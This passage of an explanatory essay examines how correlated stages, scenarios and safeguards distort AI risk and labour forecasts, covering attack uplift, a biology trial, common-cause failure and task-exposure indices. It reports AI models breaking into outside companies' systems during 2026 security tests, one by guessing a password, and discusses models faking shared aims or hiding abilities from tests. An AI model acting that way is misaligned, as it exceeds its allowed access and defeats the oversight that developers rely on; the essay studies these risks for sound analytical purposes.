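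An attack's total cost is the sum of the costs of its stages, so correlation doesn't affect the expected total, just as it doesn't affect the expected total of a count. If AI saves 90% of the cost of a stage that makes up 40% of the total, the attack becomes 36% cheaper. If a stage makes up 5% of the total, making it free saves only 5%.

But correlation matters again when a forecaster wants to know who can afford the attack. Suppose three stages cost $30,000 each and everything else costs $10,000, for a total of $100,000. AI has a 50% chance of cutting the cost of each of these stages to $10,000. The expected total is then $70,000, whether the three costs fall independently or together.

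| Attacker's budget | Stages that must become cheaper | Chance the attack is affordable if stages are independent | Chance if all depend on one AI ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | All three | 12.5% | 50% |
| $85,000 | At least one | 87.5% | 50% |

The 10% threshold can also miss a shared bottleneck. An attack with twenty stages that each take 5% of the resources has no bottleneck by this definition, but an AI ability that halved the resources needed for every stage would halve the total needed for the attack.

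Rodriguez and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 hacking challenges, and it solved 11. It solved 40% of the challenges on avoiding detection and related skills, but only about 6% of those on exploiting software flaws. They used such results to map where AI might reduce the effort an attack takes. But a success rate doesn't measure how much work the AI saves. An AI that solves a challenge 40% of the time could save an attacker a great deal of work if failures are quick to spot, or very little if a person has to check everything.

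Murray and colleagues see the two methods as complementary. They prefer probabilities because costs in time, money and knowledge are hard to express in one unit, but they accept that cost may be a simpler way to think about uplift.

### A trial of the steps and the whole

Both methods estimate the effect of AI on an attack mostly without watching people attempt one. Murray and colleagues say that controlled studies comparing people with and without AI help would be better evidence where feasible. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports such a study, carried out in a laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with the internet alone or with the internet and leading language models. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attempted five tasks that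 represent parts of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless stand-ins.

The main outcome was success at all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with language models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant, and nine successes are too few to estimate the true effect precisely. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

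Single tasks had more successes, so they provided more information. The group with language models did better on four of the five tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with language models and 55% without, but this too fell just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in an analysis they designed after seeing the results. They estimated that language models multiply the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42. The interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so it includes no effect and even a lower chance of success.

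Three tasks with an uplift of 1.42 each give an uplift of 1.42³, or 2.9, for the whole sequence only if the tasks are independent. Suppose AI raises the success rate on each task from 20% to 28.4%. If the tasks are independent, the chance of passing all three rises from 0.8% to 2.3%, an uplift of 2.9. If the same people pass all three tasks, it rises from 20% to 28.4%, an uplift of 1.42. Positive correlation makes success at the whole sequence more likely with or without AI, but here it also makes the uplift smaller.

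The trial gives some reason to expect such correlation. Hong and colleagues compared statistical models of the results and selected one in which each participant had a general skill level that affected every task. Using this model, they estimated an uplift of 1.32 for the core sequence, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The trial's rules also linked the tasks, because participants could try to produce a virus only after they had successfully grown cells. In addition, 25 participants left early or missed too many sessions, which could cause a participant to fail several tasks at once.

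The uplift also differs between tasks. The language models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often suggested wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA. If assembling DNA is the limiting task, help with growing cells will barely change the number of people who finish, even though it raises the average uplift over all tasks.

Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the group with language models was ahead at 21 of them. The steps are far from independent, because someone who never starts a task fails every step in it. A few more people starting a task can therefore put one group ahead at all of its steps. Treating the steps as independent would overstate the evidence, since a lead on at least 21 would then happen by chance only about once in 180,000 trials if language models made no difference. When Hong and colleagues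 analysed how far each participant got, the probability that language models helped was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

Before the trial, the researchers had predicted the success rate for the whole sequence from assumed success rates for its tasks, which is also how a risk model works:

| | Internet only | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed success at growing cells | 53% | 58% |
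| Assumed success at assembling DNA | 58.5% | 85.5% |
| Assumed success at producing the virus | 42% | 63% |
| All three, if independent | 13% | 31% |
| All three, as the researchers predicted | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| All three, in the trial | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The researchers' prediction is higher than the figure that assumes independence because they assumed a correlation of 0.4 between growing cells and producing the virus. Both figures were much too high, mainly because assembling DNA and producing the virus proved far harder than expected. Some correlation is plausible, but allowing for it made the prediction worse because the assumed success rates were already too high. Experts and experienced forecasters predicted the outcome directly, at 12% and 27% respectively. They were closer, but they also expected a large benefit from AI.

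Completing all the trial's tasks was easier in some ways than completing a real project. Participants did the tasks separately and received some ready-made materials, so a poor result on one task did not necessarily spoil the next. They also didn't have to obtain equipment or set up a laboratory. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against concluding that people who passed the separate tasks could complete a real project.

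The results also apply only to novices using the AI of mid-2025. Most of the models were from before the summer, and GPT-5 was available only for about the last two weeks. Participants had four hours of training in using language models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image. Better models or more skilled users could have a larger effect, and Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst case. A later trial could show more about how the steps combine if each participant used their own product from one task in the next, and if the researchers published which participants passed which tasks.

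## From many hazards to one overall risk

A government or company worried about AI usually has a list of harmful scenarios and wants one estimate of the overall risk. Different experts have often estimated the risk of each scenario separately. Some scenarios may describe the same event, and others may describe different events with the same cause, such as a new capability, an active attacker or a failed safeguard.

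### The same event in two scenarios

Suppose one analyst expects 10 serious cyberattacks on hospitals next year, and another expects 30 ransomware attacks on public services. If both forecasts include the same six ransomware attacks on public hospitals, the expected total is 34 attacks, not 40. Double counting makes even the expected number of attacks too high.

Common causes do not change the expected number of events. If a flaw in widely used software leads to an attack on a hospital and another on a water company, each attack does its own damage, and both belong in the total. An analyst can tell double counting from a common cause by asking how many entries a complete log of incidents would contain.

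For the chance that at least one scenario happens, the distinction makes no difference. With two scenarios A and B,

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(both)

and the subtraction is correct whether "both" means one event under two headings or two events with one cause. For expected damage, the analyst should subtract only the damage from events counted twice.

Forecasts of the largest risks are especially prone to double counting because their categories are so broad. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish human extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation and permanent loss of human influence over the future. They note that these outcomes may overlap. The routes to them also interact. For example, a company under pressure from competitors might release a poorly tested model that causes a disaster by pursuing goals nobody intended. One analyst might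 file the disaster under competition, another under organisational failure and a third under misaligned AI, and adding their estimates would count it three times. Sorting events by something each has only once, such as the first failure in the chain, avoids this. Sienicki and Sienicki give no overall probability, and argue that anyone making claims about overall risk must first examine alternative routes and shared vulnerabilities.

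### Nine scenarios and one capability

Suppose a list has nine scenarios that don't overlap, each with a 10% chance of happening in the next year. The chances add up to 0.9, which is the expected number of events, not the chance of at least one. If the scenarios are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9⁹, or 61%.

Suppose instead that all nine scenarios require a capability that AI has a 20% chance of reaching in time. If AI reaches it, each scenario has a 50% chance of happening, independently of the others. Each still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance of at least one happening is now 0.2 × (1 − 0.5⁹), or about 20%.

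| | Independent scenarios | One shared capability |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of events | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Chance of at least one | 61% | 20% |
| Chance of five or more | 0.1% | 10% |
| Chance of at least one if a safeguard rules out one scenario | 57% | 20% |

An insurer that pays $10 million for each event needs the expected number of events to set its premiums. Expected claims are $9 million a year whether the scenarios are independent or share the capability. The insurer also needs to know how likely it is to run out of money. If its reserves cover four events, claims will exceed them about once in 1,100 years if the scenarios are independent, and once in ten years if they share the capability.

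A regulator that wants to prevent even one such event needs the chance of at least one, which is three times higher if the scenarios are independent than if they depend on a shared capability. If the regulator also has to plan for emergencies, it needs the chance of several events in the same year, which is much higher if the scenarios share a capability. It also has to be careful when extending the yearly figure to longer periods. Over five years, independent scenarios would give a 99% chance of at least one event. But if the uncertainty is about whether AI has the shared capability at all, and that doesn't change during the five years, the chance remains about 20%.

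A developer about to release a model that might have the capability needs to know the risk if the model does have it. In that case, if nothing else prevents the events, the chance of at least one is 99.8% and the expected number is 4.5. The 20% figure is low mainly because the capability will probably not arrive, so it should not reassure a company that is about to supply it. As with attack techniques that share a weakness, a precaution against the common cause reduces the overall risk much more than one that rules out a single scenario.

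### Common-cause failure in nuclear plants

Nuclear engineers have studied this problem for decades, mostly in backup equipment. A *common-cause failure* is the failure of two or more components for a shared reason. For example, two emergency pumps may have the same faulty seal, or the same technician may have set both incorrectly. Analysts begin by grouping components that could fail together, usually because they are similar in purpose, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and Idaho National Laboratory keep a database of common-cause failures at American plants, which analysts use to estimate how often such failures happen.

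The simplest way to include these failures in a risk estimate is the *beta-factor model*. If each component fails with probability Q, the model assigns a fraction β of that probability to a shared cause that disables the whole group, and treats the rest as independent. For two components,

P(both fail) ≈ βQ + [(1 − β)Q]²

Suppose two safeguards each fail 1% of the time, and a tenth of each one's failures come from a shared cause. The shared cause disables both 0.1% of the time. The remaining failures are independent and coincide 0.9% × 0.9%, or about 0.008%, of the time. Both safeguards therefore fail together about 0.11% of the time, eleven times the 0.01% we would get if all failures were independent.

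A third safeguard of the same kind would only reduce the chance that all three fail to 0.10%, because the shared cause would disable it too. If failures were independent, the third safeguard would make joint failure a hundred times rarer. When safeguards share a cause of failure, making one of them different from the others is usually more useful than adding another of the same kind.

The model's main simplification is to assume that a shared cause always disables every component in the group, as PTC's engineering software help page *Beta Factor Model* explains. In reality, a bad batch of seals might disable only two of four pumps. An NRC handbook also covers the alpha-factor and multiple Greek letter models, which allow for such partial failures but need more data, because analysts have to estimate how often a cause disables two components, three components and so on.

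Analysts can also overestimate the risk from common causes. The NRC warns that uncertainty about how to model these causes can lead to overestimates that affect decisions. If the true β in the example were 1%, both safeguards would fail together about 0.02% of the time, and an analyst who assumed 10% would overstate that risk more than fivefold.

### Counting the test incidents of 2026

A similar problem arises when analysts use past incidents to estimate how often AI systems will cause trouble. In August 2026, Meta disclosed that one of its models had broken into an outside company's online service during a security test. In September, Google disclosed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during tests in May. The evaluation firm Irregular had run the tests for both companies. According to Hamit (2026), in *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test*, Meta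 blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular that had connected its model to the internet. Irregular later confirmed that the breaches at Meta and Google, along with others at OpenAI and Anthropic, were all part of the same issue, as The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* reported. (OpenAI's better-known breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was a separate incident.)

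An analyst who counted these as four independent failures in a year, and expected the same rate to continue, would put the chance of a year with no failures at 2%. If she counted them as one failure that affected four companies, she would put the chance at 37%. The expected number of affected companies is four a year in both cases, though one year with one shared failure is very weak evidence for any rate.

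Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, concludes that the breaches were largely one problem at one supplier and are better evidence about supplier management than about what the models can do. The shared misconfiguration, an open internet connection, explains why the breaches occurred together. But each breach also required a model that would break into the real system it found, as Gemini did in one case by guessing a password. Models from different companies may also share this tendency.

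### AI safeguards that fail together

Developers increasingly rely on several imperfect safeguards instead of one very good one, an approach called *defence in depth*. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) suggests using several independent, overlapping layers, so that if one fails the others still work. Dung and Mai (2025) believe their paper, *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, is the first to study specifically whether the layers of an actual AI system are independent.

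They give the example of ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion times. If the failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together 10% of the time, so nine of them add no protection. The beta-factor model covers the cases in between. If only a tenth of the failures are shared, all ten fail together about 1% of the time, which is a hundred million times as often as if the failures were independent.

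Dung and Mai then compared seven techniques for *alignment*, which means making AI behave as its developers intend. They looked for seven *failure modes*, conditions in which a technique has a real chance of not working. Three of the techniques are cheap and fit easily into how developers already train models. In the first, people rate a model's answers and training favours the answers they prefer. In the second, another AI does the rating. In the third, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. By Dung and Mai's analysis, all three are vulnerable if:

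- AI abilities become extreme or advance in sudden jumps;
- models learn early in training to pretend that they share their developers' aims;
- training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, causes bad behaviour in many other areas;
- checking a piece of work is not much easier than doing it;
- models that behave well in training behave dangerously in new situations.

Using all three techniques together would therefore give much less protection than three independent techniques would. Dung and Mai found debate and representation engineering to be a more promising pair. In debate, two AIs argue before a human judge. Representation engineering finds and alters the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. The two techniques share almost no failure modes, although both could fail if good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations. Nobody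 has yet shown that debate works in a leading general-purpose model.

Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and the entries are their own judgements. These judgements are not always consistent. They write that a technique called iterated amplification avoids the weaknesses of the cheap techniques, but elsewhere list deceptive models among its possible weaknesses.

Knowing that two techniques share a failure mode is also not enough to work out how correlated their failures are. Suppose a dangerous condition has a 10% chance of arising and, when it does, each technique fails half the time, independently of the other. Each fails 5% of the time overall, and both fail 2.5% of the time. If the techniques were instead vulnerable to two unrelated conditions, each with a 10% chance of arising, both would fail only 0.25% of the time. Sharing the condition makes joint failure ten times more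 likely here, but that factor depends on how common the condition is, which we can't learn from a list of shared weaknesses.

The shared fraction may also change as AI improves. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) considers software that AI models write, defend and test. If all the models have the same blind spots, one model may introduce a flaw that the second doesn't notice and the third never tests for. The paper cites evidence that models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable, and that a model acting as a judge favours models similar to itself. Suppose better models halve each safeguard's failure rate, from 1% to 0.5%, while the shared fraction rises from 10% to 40%. The chance that two safeguards both fail then rises from 0.11% to 0.20%.

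### Independence in safety cases

Some developers write a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aviation and medical regulators already require safety cases. If developers give each claim in the argument a probability and treat the claims as independent, the result can be too pessimistic or too optimistic, depending on how the argument combines them.

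Suppose a safety case depends on 20 claims, each 98% likely to be true. If the claims are independent, there is a 67% chance that they are all true. The true figure is probably higher, because claims about the same model, tested by the same people, tend to be right or wrong together. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) criticises safety cases because one false claim can invalidate the whole argument.

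Giving two separate reasons for the same conclusion can protect an argument if one of them is wrong. For example, authors might argue that a model lacks a dangerous ability and that, even if it had the ability, its safeguards would stop anyone from using it. If each reason has a 5% chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 0.25%. But both reasons may rest on tests that assume the model wasn't hiding its abilities. If that assumption accounts for two of each reason's five percentage points, the chance that both are wrong is about 2.1%, more than eight times higher. Wrongly assuming independence therefore makes the system look safer than it is, which is more dangerous than making it look riskier.

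Even with the right correlation, an estimate of overall risk doesn't account for hazards that its authors left out. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that, to keep their argument manageable, authors may define the system's use too narrowly. The *International AI Safety Report* also warns that safety cases may cover only some of the risks.

### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

Wisakanto and colleagues propose a broader method, adapted from the probabilistic risk assessment used for nuclear plants and spacecraft. They prefer rough estimates of many risks to precise estimates of a few. Assessors work through a catalogue of an AI system's features in four categories: its capabilities, its specialist knowledge, its means of acting (such as access to the internet) and the parts of society it could harm. For each feature, they describe how it could lead to harm and estimate that harm's severity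 and likelihood in broad bands, since exact probabilities would suggest more knowledge than anyone has.

To find hazards, assessors use what the framework calls *bottleneck analysis*. They imagine one feature at the highest level plausible for the system, hold the others fixed, and consider what new harms become possible. This can reveal a limiting task that AI is about to master, but it can miss harms that appear only when several features improve together.

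Assessors using the framework therefore also examine pairs of features. Knowledge of computer security and access to a company's network may each be fairly harmless, but together they could make an attack possible. Assessors consider whether a pair opens a new route to harm, worsens an existing one or changes its nature. Larger combinations quickly become too numerous to check, since twenty features make 190 pairs but 1,140 groups of three. Wisakanto and colleagues instead recommend looking for groups of three or more among known and imagined threats.

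Another tool is a list of mechanisms by which harm spreads, called *propagation operators*. Assessors apply them to the steps between an AI system and its effects on society. One operator is correlation. For example, if many hospitals adopt similar diagnostic models, a bias against one group of patients can appear in all of them at once, and small harms in each hospital can add up to a large one. If the same mechanism appears in several scenarios, those scenarios may depend on one another.

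These tools help assessors notice connections between hazards that a plain list of scenarios would not show. But the tools are mainly descriptive, so assessors still have to model the connections to estimate the chance that several hazards occur together. Wisakanto and colleagues suggest Bayesian networks for groups of related scenarios. They also make the interaction tools optional so that organisations with little time can do a simpler assessment, but this may miss the common causes that matter most for an overall figure.

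The assessment produces a report card with combined risk estimates. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that a single number for a whole system hides important differences, so they also group scenarios under broader risks, such as the failure of critical infrastructure or the breakdown of government. This helps an energy regulator, for example, find the part that concerns it. The catalogue's categories deliberately overlap so that assessors are less likely to miss a hazard, but anyone who later adds up the results has to check whether assessors found the same event under two headings.

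When team members disagree, they compare their reasoning and choose the highest estimate that seems reasonable, to avoid understating the risk. This gives each scenario a safety margin, but the margins all raise the estimates, so they don't cancel when someone adds up the scenarios. If caution doubles the estimated likelihood of each of fifty scenarios, it also doubles the expected number of events.

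## From automatable tasks to jobs and economic output

Labour forecasts start from lists of tasks. O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, lists 18,796 tasks across 923 occupations. Researchers score AI's ability to do each task, combine the scores into a figure for each job, and sometimes estimate employment or economic growth from those figures. Each way of combining the scores assumes something about how well a job or an economy functions when AI does only some of the tasks.

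### Averaging tasks into a job score

An exposure index usually gives a job the weighted average of its tasks' scores:

job score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Here s is a task's score, and w is its share of the working week or of the job's importance. If a laboratory manager spends 50% of her week on tasks that score 1, 30% on tasks that score ½ and 20% on tasks that score 0, her job scores 0.65. This is a weighted sum, so correlation between her tasks doesn't bias it. But the score would be the same whether the tasks that score 0 were tidying shelves or safety inspections the laboratory needs to stay open.

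In the best-known scoring of tasks, published in 2023, Eloundou and colleagues estimated that about 80% of US workers have jobs in which language models could help with at least a tenth of the tasks, and 19% have jobs in which they could help with at least half. Lund and colleagues describe a replication in which three newer models applied the same scoring rules, and the highest average score was 3.6 times the lowest. If a model scores all of a job's tasks too high or too low, averaging over the tasks doesn't remove the error.

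The half score for tasks that AI could speed up only with additions such as further software is a shared assumption with a similar effect. Mouchel and colleagues varied this score in the version of their index adjusted to match how people use the AI model Claude. The number of US workers in jobs scoring above 0.5 was 8.6 million when such tasks got no credit, 30.1 million with half credit and 45 million with full credit. With the 2023 scores, the number ranged even more widely, from 5.5 million to 74.1 million. No data can settle how much credit is right, because that depends on how much one wants to count software that doesn't exist yet.

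### The 47% and the 9%

In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47% of US workers were in occupations at high risk of automation, meaning a probability above 70%. They started from three abilities that machines lacked, which they called "engineering bottlenecks": perceiving and handling objects in untidy surroundings, creative intelligence and social intelligence. With a group of machine-learning experts, they judged whether 70 occupations could be fully automated. They then used a statistical model to extend those judgements to 702 occupations, based on ratings of how much each one depends on the three abilities.

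Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn objected in 2016 that people with the same job title do different tasks. They used a survey in which workers described their own tasks, and found only 9% of US jobs at high risk of automation. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026) reports that task-level estimates range from 9% to 14% across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

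The 47% and 9% figures both count the workers whose probability exceeds a cut-off. Neither is an expected number of jobs lost, which would be the sum of everyone's probabilities. Suppose 300 bookkeepers each have a 75% chance that machines will become able to do their jobs. All 300 are above the cut-off, and the expected number of automatable jobs is 225. A closer look at their tasks then shows that 100 of them have a 95% chance and the other 200 have a 65% chance. The expected number is still 225, but only 100 bookkeepers are now above the cut-off. Part of the gap between 47% and 9% could therefore arise without any disagreement about how much work machines will be able to do.

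Both studies also estimate only what technology could do. A firm may keep workers because they cost less than the machine, and automation can create new jobs elsewhere.

Even a sum of Frey and Osborne's probabilities would have a wide margin of error, because all 702 depend on the same three bottlenecks. If machines learn creative work sooner than expected, the probabilities for writers, designers and advertisers will all be too low. Something like this seems to have happened, since Gao and Huang (2026), in *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability*, rank editors, fashion designers and creative writers among the 15 most exposed of 923 occupations.

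### Output when tasks need each other

A plain average implies that nine very productive tasks can make up for one slow one. Economists who doubt this often use a production function with a *constant elasticity of substitution*. The elasticity, σ, measures how easily more of one task can replace another. For n equally important tasks,

output = [(x₁^ρ + x₂^ρ + … + xₙ^ρ) / n]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

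Each x is the amount of a task that gets done relative to today. With infinite elasticity, the formula is a plain average. As the elasticity approaches zero, output approaches the smallest x. At any elasticity below 1, every task is essential, and a single task with a finite x keeps output finite even if all the others become infinitely productive.

With σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes

output = n / (1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + … + 1/xₙ)

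Suppose a firm has ten equally important tasks, and AI makes nine of them ten times as productive. Output is 10 / (9 × 0.1 + 1) = 10 / 1.9, or 5.3 times its old level. A plain average of the productivity multiples would give 9.1 times. If the nine tasks become infinitely productive, their terms fall to zero and output is 10 / 1, or ten times its old level. The tenth task is then a limiting task, whether or not it shares a cause with the others.

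| Elasticity of substitution | Output if nine tasks become ten times as productive | Output if nine become infinitely productive |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 0.75 | 7.2 | 1,000 |
| Infinite (plain average) | 9.1 | No limit |

Further progress on the nine already-automated tasks adds almost nothing to output at low elasticities but matters a great deal at higher ones. A forecaster who is unsure of the elasticity is therefore also unsure whether better AI at those tasks would add much.

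This kind of total also depends on correlation. Suppose each of the ten tasks has a 50% chance of becoming ten times as productive by 2030. Expected average productivity is then 5.5 times today's, whether or not the tasks are correlated. At an elasticity of 0.5, expected output is also 5.5 times today's if all ten tasks depend on one shared bottleneck, because output will either stay the same or rise tenfold. If the tasks are independent, expected output is only about twice today's, since a few tasks nearly always lag and hold back the rest. Wrongly assuming independence would therefore understate expected output by nearly two-thirds.

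### Working on what is left

In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer proposed a related model, the O-ring model, in which the qualities of the tasks multiply, as the success rates of independent steps do. If nine tasks each succeed 99% of the time and a tenth succeeds 50% of the time, the product is sound only 46% of the time. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes the economist Charles Jones on how the 1986 explosion of the US space shuttle Challenger partly inspired Kremer's theory. The shuttle exploded because rubber seals called O-rings became brittle in the cold and leaked.

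Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add a worker with a fixed amount of time to divide among the tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can do the others better. To see how much this might matter, suppose she has four tasks, spends ten hours a week on each, and produces quality in proportion to the hours she puts in. If a machine takes one task and does it as well as she did, she has 13.3 hours for each of the other three, and the product of the qualities rises by a factor of 1.33³, or 2.4. It rises by 19% even if the machine is only half as good as she was. (Quality that keeps pace with hours is a generous assumption.)

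Automating one task therefore changes how much a firm gains from automating another. Gans and Goldfarb show that firms may have to automate several tasks together to profit, even when the machines improve gradually. They also show that workers' income can rise when a firm automates part of a job, because the tasks left to people become more valuable. They conclude that the usual averaged exposure indices overstate how many workers AI will displace when tasks depend on one another. Their result concerns partial automation, and workers gain only if they still have tasks to concentrate on. Total employment would also depend on how much more customers buy when each worker produces more.

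The order of the tasks matters too. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues divide a job into a sequence of steps. A worker can do a step by hand, give it to AI and check the result, or let AI pass its result unchecked to the next AI step. A run of AI steps with a single check at the end is a *chain*. For example, a data scientist might define a business question herself, then have AI find the data, analyse them and draft a report. She would check only the draft before presenting the findings.

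Because a chain of AI steps needs only one check, a worker may save time by including a step that she would otherwise do faster by hand. Suppose she has to find data and then draft a report. Checking a result takes her 20 minutes, AI succeeds at any one step 90% of the time, and she has it try again whenever it fails. Drafting the report with AI then takes 20 / 0.9, or about 22 minutes of her time. Finding the data would take her another 22 minutes if she gave AI that step separately, but only 15 by hand. If AI does both steps in one chain, it succeeds 81% of the time and takes 20 / 0.81, or about 25 minutes of her time in total, compared with 37 if she finds the data herself.

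The same example shows why adoption can be sudden. If AI's success rate at finding the data is below about 60%, the worker saves time by doing that step herself, so an improvement from 40% to 55% doesn't change what she does. Once the rate passes 60%, she hands the step over. A forecaster who watched only how people use AI would see no progress and then a jump. The calculation also assumes that a retry is as likely to succeed as the first attempt. If a model that fails a task once will probably fail it again, as METR's repeated runs suggest, long chains are less attractive than the calculation implies.

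AI should help most in jobs where the steps it can do are consecutive. A lecturer's research, slides and examples are all part of preparation, so AI can do them in one sequence. A tutor uses similar material in short bursts between a student's questions, and each burst would need its own check. The two jobs could still have the same average exposure score.

Demirer and colleagues looked for this pattern by combining O*NET tasks with the 2023 exposure scores and records of how people use Claude. They found that the steps done with AI occur in runs, and that AI does a smaller share of a job when the exposed steps are scattered, even if overall exposure is the same. When they compared similar steps across occupations, AI was more likely to do a step in occupations where it also did the neighbouring ones. This fits the theory, but a bottleneck shared by neighbouring steps could also explain it,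 for instance if they all depend on records still on paper. A language model supplied the order of the steps, so mistakes in that order could also affect the results.

### How weak links could slow growth

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply the same production function to the whole US economy. If tasks that now account for a share s of all spending became infinitely productive, and nothing else changed, output would rise by a factor of

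(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software makes up about 2% of the US economy, so at an elasticity of 0.5, infinite software would make the country only 2% richer. Jones and Tonetti then suppose that AI becomes infinitely productive at half of all paid work, which is about a third of the economy. At their preferred elasticity of 0.3, output rises by 19% (18% in the paper). At 0.5 it rises by 50%, and at 0.75 it more than triples.

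They choose 0.3 partly because studies of how easily machines replace labour mostly find elasticities between 0.3 and 0.7. They argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower still, because those studies include cases where a machine takes over a person's task, which makes machines and labour look easier to exchange. They also note that computing power has grown enormously since 2000, while the share of business income that pays for computers has fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0%. The formula predicts this when the elasticity is below 1, because whatever becomes abundant also becomes cheap.

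To see how much automation mattered in the past, Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the tasks in each industry and estimate how far each had been automated over time. By this measure, machines did 33% of tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023. They estimate that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. If no further tasks had been automated after 1950, at least 87% of productivity growth since then would not have happened. These figures depend heavily on the tool's estimates. If the true pace of automation was half the estimated pace, the minimum gap in annual improvement between machines and people falls from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1.

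Jones and Tonetti then simulate the future in a model where growth produces new ideas, ideas improve machines, and better machines take over more tasks, including the work of finding ideas. People get better at their tasks by only 0.5% a year. The two versions differ in how fast machines improve:

| | Machines improve as in the whole private economy | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
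|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people in yearly improvement | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Yearly growth at the start | 2% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | Over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income | 13% above the old trend in 2060 | Infinite before 2060, unless some essential task always needs people |

In the slower version, the first 75 years are almost the same whether machines eventually do every task or people keep 3% of them permanently. In the faster version, growth is already twice the past trend at the start.

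Both simulations assume that tasks become automatable one after another, along a smooth curve fitted to data from 1950 to 2023, so no single advance makes a large group of tasks automatable at once. If many of the remaining tasks share a bottleneck, growth could be slower than in the simulations until someone removes it, and faster afterwards.

### Allowing for failures and bottlenecks

The usual exposure scores also ignore how often AI fails. Anthropic (2026) had its model Claude review records of its own use from November 2025 and judge whether it had succeeded. The success rate fell as tasks got longer. Anthropic then recalculated how much of each job Claude could do, weighting tasks by both importance and success rate. Some jobs, such as data entry, still scored high. Counting failures cut the company's forecast of AI's effect on productivity roughly in half, according to The Decoder's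 *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*.

Failures can greatly reduce the time AI saves. Suppose AI cuts an hour-long task to 12 minutes, saving 48 minutes. If it fails 30% of the time and the worker then has to do the task by hand, the average time is 12 + 0.3 × 60 = 30 minutes, which reduces the saving to 30 minutes. When tasks complement one another, it also matters which tasks AI fails at. If AI makes nine out of ten tasks five times as productive but doesn't help with the tenth, average task productivity rises to 4.6 times its original level, but with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, output rises to only 3.6 times its original level.

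Two indices from 2026 deal with bottlenecks inside a single task. Gao and Huang break O*NET's tasks into 2,087 kinds of work activity and have language models rate how well AI could do each one and how much harm a failure could cause. They combine the two ratings into a score between 0 and 1 for each activity, then give each task the lowest score among its activities. In their example, a task has four activities that score 1 and one that scores 0 because a mistake could kill someone, so the task scores 0 instead of the average, 0.8.

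Mouchel and colleagues instead have their models rate each task by the part that takes most of the time. The two rules can give opposite answers. Suppose an engineer's review of a bridge design has five activities. AI can do four of them, which take up 95% of the time, but only a licensed engineer can sign the result:

| Rule for scoring the task | Score |
|---|---|
| Average of the five activities | 0.8 |
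| Lowest activity, as in Gao and Huang | 0 |
| Activity that takes most of the time, as in Mouchel and colleagues | 1 |

The time rule is better for estimating how much of the engineer's time AI could save, and the minimum is better for judging whether the firm could do without her. But the minimum tends to fall as a researcher divides a task more finely, because there are more chances for one activity to score low. Gao and Huang also define an activity's score as the probability that AI will fully automate it within one to three years, so the minimum is only an upper limit on the chance that AI will automate the whole task in that time. If five activities each have a 70% chance and are independent, the minimum is 70%, but the chance that AI will automate all five is only about 17%.

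Both indices return to a weighted average when they combine tasks into a job, so a job with one indispensable task that AI can't do may still score high. In Gao and Huang's results, only 4.4% of occupations score 0.6 or more, with data scientists highest at 0.71. Assuming that firms will take more or less risk changes the scores but hardly changes the ranking. Gao and Huang present the index as a comparison between jobs, not a forecast of jobs lost.

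Mouchel and colleagues give their models the bottleneck instructions together with news articles, research abstracts and descriptions of working conditions. Before any adjustment to match Claude's use, this lowers the number of US workers in jobs scoring above 0.5 from 69 million to 39 million. They didn't test the instructions alone, so it's unknown how much of the drop comes from looking for bottlenecks.

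### How firm are the weak links?

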